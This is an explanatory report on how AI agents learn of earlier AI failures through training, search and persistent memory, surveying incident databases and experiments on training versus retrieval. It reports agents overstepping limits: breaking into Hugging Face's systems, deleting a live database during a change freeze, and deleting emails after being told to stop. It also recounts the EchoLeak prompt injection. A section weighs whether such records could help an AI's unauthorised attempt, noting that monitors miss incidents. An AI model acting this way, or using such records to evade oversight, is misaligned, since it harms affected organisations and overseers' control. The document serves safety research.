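# How AI agents retrieve records of earlier AI failures through search and persistent memory

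## Two ways an AI agent can know of an earlier failure

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. People record agents' failures in incident reports, which are written accounts of harms, failures or unauthorized acts by AI systems. These reports range from short news items to long technical post-mortems, and several public databases collect them.

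A later agent can learn what a failure report contains through training, if the report's contents were in the model's training data, or through retrieval, if the agent reads them in a search result or saved note while it works. A developer who wants to keep a report from an agent has to take different steps in each case, and at different times.

### Weights and context

A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Developers set these weights by training the model on text that includes nothing published after a certain date, the training cutoff. At inference time, when people use the trained model, its weights stay fixed but its context changes. The context is the text the model can read while it works, including its instructions, the user's messages, search results and recalled notes. A session is one stretch of work within one context, and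 the context is lost when the session ends.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by where they can store new information. A frozen system keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. Some systems accumulate information in the context and lose it when the session ends. Others write to an external store that outlasts the session, without changing the weights. In a fourth group, still mostly confined to research, the weights themselves change after release. Changing an ordinary model's weights takes a deliberate act, such as a new training run.

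This distinction may not last. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning after their training ends (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). Such a model would blur the line between the two routes, because something it read one day could be in its weights the next.

### One report on both routes

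In an invented example, a pharmacy chain lets an agent order its stock. In March the agent places orders above its spending limit for nine days, until a bookkeeper notices that the invoices don't match the budget. In April the company publishes a four-page account of what the agent did, what its instructions were and how the bookkeeper caught the error.

Some months later, a developer gathers text for a new model. A crawler, which is a program that follows links and copies pages, collects the account along with a huge number of other documents. The developer's filters remove duplicates and spam, and they may remove the account too. If they don't, the account is used in training, where the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each prediction slightly better. The account is only four pages long, so it changes the weights very little.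 The finished model might tell the whole story, give only the gist, or confuse it with another case. It is more likely to remember the story well if many newspapers retold it. Whatever the model did learn is then present in every session for every user, usually with no indication of where it came from.

Training can also change a model in response to an earlier failure without giving it an account of what happened. Suppose the developer hears of the March incident and trains the model in a simulated pharmacy with a spending limit, penalising it for overspending. The incident has then influenced the model's weights, although the training text never mentioned it.

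In the retrieval case, the model's training cutoff fell in January, two months before the incident, so its weights contain nothing about the pharmacies. In May, another company asks an agent built on this model to check what has gone wrong elsewhere and then set up stock ordering. The agent searches for purchasing agents that exceeded their budgets. The search tool returns the April account, so the context now contains the account's text, word for word, with its address and date. The agent can quote the account and set its own spending alerts accordingly. A second copy of the model, working for somebody else that afternoon, has none of this information unless it runs its own search.

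A report that enters a conversation through a search could in principle later become training material. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the relevant setting on.

### How a search tool works

A search happens only if the model generates a query. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states that Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as coding concepts. Developers can make Claude search more or less readily through the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. So an agent that treats stock ordering as a routine programming job might never look for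 the pharmacy account.

The search engine looks up the query in an index that its crawlers compiled beforehand, not on the live web. The index links words, or numerical representations of meaning, to the pages where they occur. A page missing from the index cannot appear in the results, however relevant it is. The engine ranks the matches, typically by how well each page fits the query and by signals such as its age and how many other sites link to it, and returns only the top results to the agent.

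Each result from Anthropic's search tool includes the page's address, title, date of last update and content. The basic version loads every result into the model's context. In newer versions, Claude can first write and run a short program to filter the results. Only what passes the filter enters the context, so Claude may never read a report that the search found. A separate fetch tool returns the text of the page at a given address.

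The agent can search many times, and each query can build on the last. If the pharmacy account names the software behind the ordering agent, the next search can use that name. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact takes one to three searches, and comparative research takes ten or more. Each search costs one cent, plus the cost of processing the text, so expense is unlikely to stop an agent from looking.

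### How persistent memory works

Persistent memory is a store that an agent writes to and reads from across sessions. Products differ in what writes the notes and how the notes are loaded back into the context.

With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model writes the records itself. Claude can view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory, but it only requests each operation; the customer's own software carries it out and stores the files. When a developer switches the tool on, the system prompt automatically includes an instruction to look at the memory directory before doing anything else, to record progress, and to assume that the context might vanish at any moment. The model then receives a list of file names and sizes and opens the files that look useful for the task, so a file's name strongly affects whether the model reads it. If a note about the pharmacy incident were in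 a file called "ordering limits", the model would probably find it the next time somebody asked for an ordering system, but it might miss the same note in a file called "April notes".

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, saves memories in a background process. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex waits until a session has been idle for some time, skips short sessions, removes secrets and condenses what is useful into files on the user's machine. These files can record preferences, project conventions and "known pitfalls". An optional setting keeps every session that used web search out of memory, so a report the agent found that way would not become a lasting note.

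ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. It looks for context in the user's history when that is likely to improve the response, not for every answer. OpenAI says remembered details can also shape the wording of a web search, so an agent's memory may influence what it finds next. The Claude apps save memories as separate topics during a conversation. They can also search old chats using retrieval-augmented generation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. This method finds passages that match a query and puts them into the context before the model answers.

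An agent that searches can read the published text, while one that relies on memory usually sees only a condensed note. If the note left out the bookkeeper, the agent won't learn about her from anything else in the later session.

### The public web, private memory and shared memory

The stores an agent can draw on differ in who can write to them. Almost anyone can publish on the public web, and any agent with a search tool can read what they publish. A competitor's agent can find the pharmacy company's account as easily as the company's own agent can. If a newspaper gets the story wrong, the company cannot correct the newspaper's page.

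A private memory serves only one agent. If the pharmacy's agent saves a note that large orders need approval, only that agent benefits from the note in later sessions.

Shared memory is a persistent store that several agents, or several copies of one model, can read and write. Anthropic offers this in its Managed Agents service, where each session starts with an empty context. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* lists "prior mistakes" among the things a store can carry from one session to the next. Many sessions can use one store at the same time and read what the others write. A store holds up to 2,000 documents of about 25,000 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 50 million tokens in total. That is far more than a model can take into its context at once, so the agent has to choose what to open. Sessions can write to a store by default, and Anthropic warns that hostile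 text from a web page could get into it and that later sessions would read that text as trusted memory.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, promotes agents' ability to "share what they've learned with each other" as an advantage. It also credits memory with cutting first-pass errors by 97% at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. That figure comes from a customer testimonial, and the announcement does not explain how Rakuten measured it. The announcement does show that learning from recorded mistakes is an intended use of the product.

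Claude Tag, an assistant for workplace chat channels, has both private and shared memory. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, a decision that Claude notes in one public channel is available in the others. Notes from a private channel stay in that channel's own store, although Claude can read the workspace's shared memory while it works there. Agents can also share memory without such a product, through any folder or message board that several of them can both read and write, even if nobody intended it for that use.

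### Which agents have search and memory

Widely used agents now have both web search and memory across sessions. Every current Claude model supports web search through Anthropic's API, and in Managed Agents it is on by default. OpenAI's documentation describes web search as an ordinary part of using ChatGPT and Codex, and every ChatGPT plan includes Codex. Memory across sessions is nearly as common, but the companies' 2026 documentation shows that the default settings vary.

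| Product | Is memory on? | Where the memories are available | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Depends on plan, region and settings | The same user's later chats | OpenAI |
| Codex | Off by default; not offered at launch in the European Economic Area, the UK or Switzerland | The same user's later sessions | OpenAI |
| Claude apps | On by default for Free, Pro and Max plans; off by default for Team and Enterprise | The same user's later chats and cloud tasks | Anthropic |
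| Claude Managed Agents | On once a developer attaches a store | Every session with the same store | Anthropic |
| Claude Tag (public beta) | Memory builds up by channel | The whole workspace, for notes from public channels | Anthropic |

### The single-try premise

Whether agents can learn from records of failure bears on an older argument about catastrophic risk, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Yudkowsky's premise is that people must get alignment, the task of making an AI's aims safe for the people around it, right on the "first critical try". Engineers can learn a lot from weak systems, whose failures they survive, but if a system powerful enough to kill everyone failed, nobody would be left to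 study the failure. Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the lack of the unlimited retries that science normally has.

Yudkowsky also argues in the essay that developers cannot train a system for a very large act by letting it fail at that act repeatedly. His example is destroying all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. Nobody gets "1000 failed tries" at that, because people will notice. He considers this bad news because the system's abilities and its alignment would both have to extend far beyond anything it met in training. But the same point can also be read more comfortingly, since an AI that set out to seize power would be doing so for the first time, without practice, against people likely to notice its mistakes.

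In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, Christiano (2022) accepted that there is only one critical try but rejected the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment before it. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. Christiano expected experiments, toy models of alignment failures and ordinary trial and error to teach people a great deal, although he conceded that nothing would force developers to solve alignment before they built AGI. He also doubted that a system needs to practice a large project from start to finish. He thought early powerful systems would probably train on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine what they had learned.

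Christiano was writing about what people can learn, but his distinction also applies to machines. An agent may have only one chance at something and still know how others fared at smaller versions of it. If later systems can read about earlier attempts to gain power, a system making its first serious attempt could learn from those records. How much this weakens the comforting reading depends on what the records contain and whether small failures are similar enough to a serious attempt to teach anything about it.

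## What incident reports contain and what a later system could gain from them

Public records of earlier AI failures vary widely in detail. Many consist of a few sentences drawn from a news story, while a handful run to dozens of pages and give dates, causes and a list of what the developer changed. An agent that searches these records can learn only what somebody wrote down.

### Public collections of incidents

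A small nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs the AI Incident Database, an index of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) justifies the database by comparing AI with aviation and other mature industries, which collect records of their failures to improve safety. AI companies had no such collective memory and kept making the same mistakes. The database then held more than 1,000 reports. By mid-November 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1828, and a single incident can have several reports.

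Visitors to the AI Incident Database can search the full text of its reports, filter them or browse them as a list. They can also use a map that places incidents with similar reports close together. Anyone can download the complete database, so an agent that can run code could search it on its own machine. The *About* page lists engineers, product developers, public relations managers, researchers and the general public as users. It doesn't list AI agents, but an agent with a search tool can read the same pages.

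A typical entry in the AI Incident Database has a title, a date, a short description and links to news reports. Incident 37, which links to 34 reports, concerns an experimental hiring tool at Amazon. According to its description, Amazon reportedly trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Most titles include words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly" because the editors usually rely on press reports.

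Most entries in the database don't involve agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27 and political influence campaigns for 25, while agents and cybersecurity together accounted for 11. In one of those 11, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta executive's emails even though she had told it to stop. Atherton, the lead editor, warns against reading such counts as rates. For instance, the batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because he had noticed fake election videos there and worked backward through the local press. The site credits him with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93, so what an agent can find there depends heavily on one person's research.

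The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a much larger collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which software compiles. It listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where an AI system led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Another model then writes each entry's title and summary from three of the articles.

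The OECD does not check the articles for accuracy. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate entry. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to learn from a failure, because investigators seldom finish within four days. A search of the monitor therefore returns mostly a language model's summaries of early news coverage. Some hazards are only warnings, such as a December 2026 entry that records Elon Musk's remark that AI could lead to human extinction.

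Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a smaller collection about agents only. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the existing databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and 2026. Each record quotes a supporting source and marks as missing any field that the sources do not settle. In one case from July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave everything alone.

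More than half of the registry, 285 records, comes from researchers who demonstrated a weakness or reported one to the vendor. Only 5 of those events did real harm. Another 92 records describe failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of these did real harm. An agent or engineer reading about a failure would want to know which safeguards were in place and whether they worked. Kumar and colleagues tried to record this but left it out of their statistics because the sources covered it so poorly.

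The collections also differ in what they count as an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD and the European Union's AI Act define an incident by harm that has occurred. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A near-miss report is often more instructive than a report of harm because it can explain what stopped the failure.

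### Accounts by developers and outside investigators

The longest accounts come from the companies involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI published a notice on 21 July and updated it on 29 July and 26 August. The August update directed readers to its full findings, so a copy of the notice saved on the first day would be much less detailed than the same page five weeks later.

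OpenAI's full technical report is 37 pages long. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July.

Sometimes the affected organisation writes the incident report. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI described how agents had attempted exploits on its website while the firm Trajectory Labs was testing the agents. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 1828. Epoch named no models or developers because it had not verified which ones were involved. An affected organisation can describe what reached its systems, but it usually has no access to the agent's instructions or reasoning.

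### A short entry and a long report compared

On 9 November 2026 a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on the first day of a passenger trial. The database entry, Incident 1825, reproduces the city's brief notice. The table compares that notice with OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in.

| | Toyooka bus (AI Incident Database) | Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
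| Harm | The bus hit a wall; nobody was hurt | Agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Cause | Unknown; the investigation continues | The agents were trying to solve their test tasks, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test |
| Sequence of events | The bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle | A dated account that begins in May, with a separate list of key technical events |
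| Detection | Not stated | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended; staff had seen earlier alerts |
| Changes afterwards | The city suspended the service | A plan for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response |

The bus notice contains almost nothing a later system could act on. It includes the reason the bus swerved but not the reason it failed to detect or avoid the wall, which the designer of another bus would need to know. The city has promised to announce the cause, so the record may improve.

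OpenAI's report is far more useful, both to a security engineer and to an agent attempting something similar. It describes the technical steps of the break-in at length and explains that staff linked an alert on 27 June to the agents' activity but decided they did not need to stop the test. Another company could use that passage to improve its response to alerts, but any reader could also learn from it that an alert does not always lead to action.

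### What investigators want reports to include

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from safety-critical fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent did, such as overlooking or misreading an input, choosing badly or carrying out an action incorrectly.

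News stories seldom include enough detail for investigators to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that incident reports include some of the information and that developers keep the more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for every component, including the model's reasoning, with times and anonymous user and session identifiers |
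| The system | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents, a log of changes, and access to the system so that investigators can rerun the event |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions, instructions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned and what errors occurred |

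Existing public databases do not systematically collect the logs, system details and tool information on this list. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the effect with EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make it disclose confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. The public notices describe what happened but omit the material that would show why Copilot complied. It might have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or recognised them and complied anyway. Outsiders can't tell which error occurred, and each would need a different fix.

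Much of what investigators ask for would also help a later agent. The exact version would show whether the failure involved the agent's own model. The list of tools would show which permissions mattered, and the reasoning would show which plans earlier agents tried and where they went wrong. Ezell and colleagues based their division on privacy and commercial confidentiality, but it would also keep the most instructive material off the open web. Outsiders could not then check the developer's account, and Ezell and colleagues already consider the means of holding private analyses accountable inadequate.

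### Consulting the record to avoid a harm

People created the incident databases to prevent repeated failures, and an agent can use them for the same purpose, but finding the right case is hard. Searching by product name works badly because a popular model appears in incidents from many unrelated uses, and the most relevant incident may involve a different model.

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method that compares systems by their intended purpose. Trustible, a company that sells AI governance software and sponsors the database, has a language model write a short statement of purpose for each incident, as someone might have written it before the system's release. The model writes a similar statement for each use a customer plans. The software then converts the statements into numerical representations of their meaning and looks for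 close matches. A company that plans to use a code-completion tool can then find an incident in which a different code-completion tool produced unlicensed code.

Trustible runs this matching for its customers' staff, but an agent could do something similar with an ordinary search tool. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to order surgical gloves. Before starting, the agent runs a few searches for failures of systems that buy supplies and finds the invented pharmacy's account of its overspending agent. It then asks the hospital for a daily spending alert and for a person to approve large orders, which nobody there had thought of.

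Kornilova and colleagues do not report testing whether their matches prevented harm. They warn that the database favours events that attracted media or academic attention, so a search without matches does not mean that a plan is safe. An agent reassured by an empty result could be worse off than one that never searched. A language model writes the statements of purpose, so they can also misrepresent the cases.

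### The case that records help unwanted attempts

An agent attempting something its developers forbid could read the same pages. Records of other systems' failures could then make up for some of the practice that a system would lack on Yudkowsky's single critical try. The argument that they would do so needs four premises:

1. The system can find the record and read it.
2. The record contains facts that affect whether an attempt succeeds.
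3. Those facts still hold where the system is operating.
4. The system gains more from the record than the people defending against it do.

If all four are true, publishing a failure raises the chance that a later attempt succeeds. The argument does not establish whether any system would make such an attempt.

Most current agents have web search, so they can easily find the records. The contents limit them more, because entries like the one on the Toyooka bus, which offer nothing that would help an attempt, vastly outnumber the long technical reports. The long reports matter most, and their passages on detection may matter most of all, because a company may use the same monitoring across many tasks. The pharmacy's account, for example, shows that somebody there compares invoices with the budget. Research on incidents can provide similar information about a whole industry. Sidhu and colleagues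 cite an analysis of incidents in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Engineers can use that figure to argue for better monitors, and an agent could infer from it that automated monitors miss a good deal. But a record could also discourage an attempt if it shows that somebody usually notices.

The premise that the facts still hold faces more objections. Developers often fix a weakness once they know of it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, and many reports appear only after the repair. An agent that relied on such a report would be trying to exploit a weakness that no longer exists. How often this happens is uncertain, because public sources contain little information about safeguards and repairs. A repair may also leave similar weaknesses open. By 6 July OpenAI had fixed the problems it had found in one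 of its internal services, but from 8 July agents exploited a different, previously unknown weakness in the same service. This does not show that the agents had learned from a record.

Another objection is that the cases are too few and too varied to yield reliable rules. Kumar and colleagues found 487 over five years, spread across twelve attack surfaces, which are the parts of a system through which a failure or attack can occur. But an agent doesn't need general rules if one recorded case closely resembles its own situation, and Trustible's matching suggests that useful resemblances exist between systems built on different software. A shared purpose is enough to justify a warning, though it may not be enough to make a method work again. For example, advice to monitor spending applies to nearly every purchasing agent, but the details of one company's controls may not apply anywhere else.

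Reports can also be wrong or out of date. The OECD doesn't verify its articles, and editors at the AI Incident Database sometimes revise titles as they review older records. An agent can compare several accounts of the same event, but most incidents have only brief press coverage. Errors probably do more harm to an agent acting against its developers than to a cautious one. The hospital makes an unnecessary check if its agent believes a false warning, whereas an agent that is mistaken about a safeguard during an unauthorised attempt may fail, be detected and have no chance to try again.

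The hardest premise to establish is that a later system gains more from an incident report than the people defending against it do. Defenders read the same report, and one good repair works against every later agent, whether or not that agent has read about the failure. The company where the failure happened has the complete logs, which the public report leaves out, so publication probably helps defenders there more than it helps the system.

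Other developers are in a weaker position because, as Ezell and colleagues note, each company keeps its own incident data and has little incentive to share some of its findings. A smaller developer may have only the public report, and may lack the staff to act on it. McGregor complained in 2021 that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes, which suggests that lessons spread slowly. Neither paper measures how many developers adopt a given repair or how long they take. Those figures could determine how much an agent gains from reading about a weakness, since it would benefit mainly where nobody has fixed the problem.

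### An invented calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the spread of repairs. Suppose an unauthorised attempt succeeds 5% of the time when the agent has read nothing about earlier attempts. The calculation uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because multiplying a probability directly can give a result above 100%. Here the odds are 0.05 divided by 0.95, or about 0.053.

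Suppose further that reading the record multiplies the odds of success by 1.5, and that the repairs defenders make after reading it multiply the odds by 0.4. Together, these effects make the odds 0.053 × 1.5 × 0.4, or about 0.032, which is a probability of about 3.1% (0.032 / 1.032). Reading the record helps the agent, but the attempt is still less likely to succeed than if nobody had published anything.

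At a company that did not adopt the repairs, only the agent's gain applies, so the same publication makes the company less safe. The odds rise from 0.053 to 0.053 × 1.5, or about 0.079, which is a probability of about 7.3%.

If attempts are spread evenly across companies, publication lowers the average chance of success only when more than about 54% of the companies adopt the repairs. The required share is higher if attempts are more common at companies without the repairs. If publication multiplies the agent's odds of success by 1.5, a repair must multiply those odds by less than about 0.67 to reduce the risk at a company that adopts it.

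The incident collections cannot replace these invented figures with real ones. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates or show whether safeguards work. It doesn't count agent runs without incidents or include matched systems that differ only in their safeguards.

An experiment could supply some of the numbers. Researchers would give the same model the same tasks in a sealed test environment, with and without the record in its context and with and without the repairs in place. Runs with neither would give the starting rate, and comparing the four combinations would give the two multipliers. All four are needed because the effects of the record and the repairs may not be independent. If a repair makes the record's advice useless, the agent could gain nothing from the record where the repair exists, and multiplying by 1.5 there would be wrong.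 The researchers would also need to vary the record, since a two-sentence entry and a 37-page report could have very different effects.

Small effects on rare events take many runs to detect. Each group would need roughly 1,700 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 7.3% rate from a 5% rate at the usual 5% significance level. The result would apply only to the model, tasks and records tested. Researchers would have to measure separately how often agents search for such records unprompted. Measuring the share of companies that adopt a repair would require audits or surveys that record who fixed what, and how soon after publication.

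## Experiments comparing retrieval with training

Several research groups have given language models information through training, context, or both, and measured what the models did with it. They used biology papers, invented facts, news events and stories about AI. None of these studies used incident reports, so any conclusion about incident reports is an inference. A model usually makes better use of a new fact when the text is in its context, while training can change how the model behaves, sometimes in ways its developers did not expect.

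### Knowledge removed from the training data

A developer can try to keep a model ignorant of a subject by removing text about that subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biology related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model received all the text. For the others, software flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, which removed about 8% of all documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. A milder filter used a small classifying model in the final stage to keep the flagged documents that were harmless.

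The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the removed biology, and about as well on other subjects. They also resisted relearning the removed biology when the researchers trained them for up to 10,000 further steps on about 300 million tokens of it. They withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues then supplied the missing knowledge through the context. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Models trained on filtered data did well when they could see the abstract, so filtering had not stopped them from using knowledge they had never learned. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material,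 did impair the answers, but it failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

A failure that happens after the training cutoff is missing from the weights, just as if a perfect filter had removed it. The result therefore suggests that a model that was never trained on the pharmacy chain's account could still use it. But the test covered only the easiest part of the job, because the researchers gave the models the right passage and the passage contained the answer. The hospital's agent has to find the account and then use four pages about pharmacies to work out what to do about surgical gloves. The models in the test were also small, had no tools and had not been trained to follow instructions.

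### Flexible use of new facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either by putting them in its context or by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. One set of sentences described fictional celebrities. A sentence might name a film director and then her film, and the test would give the film and ask for the director. With all the sentences in its context, the model answered almost every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, because it chose names it had seen in that position during training.

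This matters for an agent that is about to act, because it starts from a situation and needs a relevant case. A model that learned the pharmacy story in training might be able to describe it when someone names the chain, but might not mention it when asked what can go wrong when software orders stock.

The gap was smaller in tests using 2,200 short articles that Lampinen and colleagues wrote about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Putting the articles in context still worked better overall than fine-tuning, but it barely helped with categories about which the articles gave only one fact. The fine-tuned model could reverse some statements, perhaps because other articles supported the same conclusion. After the researchers added model-written rephrasings of the facts and inferences from them to the training data, fine-tuning matched or beat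 context in many tests.

A famous incident gets similar treatment without any effort by the developer, because hundreds of journalists retell it from different angles and draw conclusions from it. Training may therefore teach a model to use well-known failures flexibly. A four-page account on one company's website isn't retold this way, so having the text in the context probably has the largest advantage over training for accounts like this.

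Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested models on real events that took place after the models were trained. They collected descriptions of 2024 events from Wikipedia and had two other models write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions, each of which required combining several facts. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

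| Model | No new information | Fine-tuned on the text | Retrieval | Fine-tuned on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B, trained to follow instructions | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning on questions and answers scored highest, but it requires writing thousands of questions about the events. It may also have taught the models the format of the test, a problem that Yang and colleagues acknowledge for this kind of training. Most AI incidents have no such questions written about them, and a crawler collects only plain text. Fine-tuning on plain text raised accuracy by only four to seven percentage points, compared with 38 to 43 points for retrieval. The plain-text training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so more intensive training on the same articles might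 raise accuracy further.

Even with retrieval, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers were wrong. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several weaknesses that could cause such errors. Retrieval software cuts documents into pieces, which can separate facts that belong together. The top results may omit a necessary piece, and a model may overlook or misread a passage in a long context. Long incident reports are especially prone to these problems because the cause may be on page 5 and the repair on page 30.

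### What training does to conduct

Knowing about a failure does not in itself make a model more likely to repeat it, but training can unintentionally change what a model is inclined to do. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers that contained insecure code and did not mention the weaknesses. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) puts the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks at about 20%, up from 0% before the fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues (2025) reported the same kind of effect from examples placed in the context, so a model's behavior can change without changes to its weights.

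In Betley and colleagues' data, the model writes insecure code as though it were a normal answer, whereas an incident report describes what another system did and calls it a failure. That framing probably matters a great deal, because emergent misalignment did not appear when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational. The number of examples matters too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 sets of training data reported to cause emergent misalignment, but its experiments use only sets with at least 4,000 examples, to reduce the risk that a weak result comes from too little data. One report that quotes a few of an agent's commands supplies far fewer examples. Thousands of raw logs from failed agents, without commentary, would be closer to the harmful sets.

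*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied text that describes AI conduct from the outside, as incident reports do. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the material about AI. Two of the models received ordinary web text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs facing a serious choice acted either badly or well. Each model was then tested on 4,174 scenarios that offered a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would serve many different aims.

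| Training text | Harmful choices in scenarios like those in the invented documents | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of good conduct | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad conduct amounted to about 5.5 billion tokens. At 600 tokens a page, that is about 250,000 times the length of OpenAI's 37-page account of the Hugging Face break-in. The stories raised harmful choices by only six percentage points in the matching scenarios and had no effect in the others. After further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests, the model trained on the stories made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct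 easier to target in later training.

Removing most discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed fiction and commentary along with accounts of real failures, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the real failures. The stories of good conduct often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it, much as a near-miss report would describe an agent that stopped itself.

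OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak et al., March 2026) repeated part of this work on a model about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of the same documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats, and in tests where the model acted as an agent, stories of good and bad conduct made no consistent difference. On one chat benchmark, the model trained on the bad stories did better. The researchers caution that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, their result makes it less likely that a handful of incident reports in the training text would noticeably change how a modern agent behaves.

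A small amount of later training can also outweigh a large number of documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit lowered the rate to 13%.

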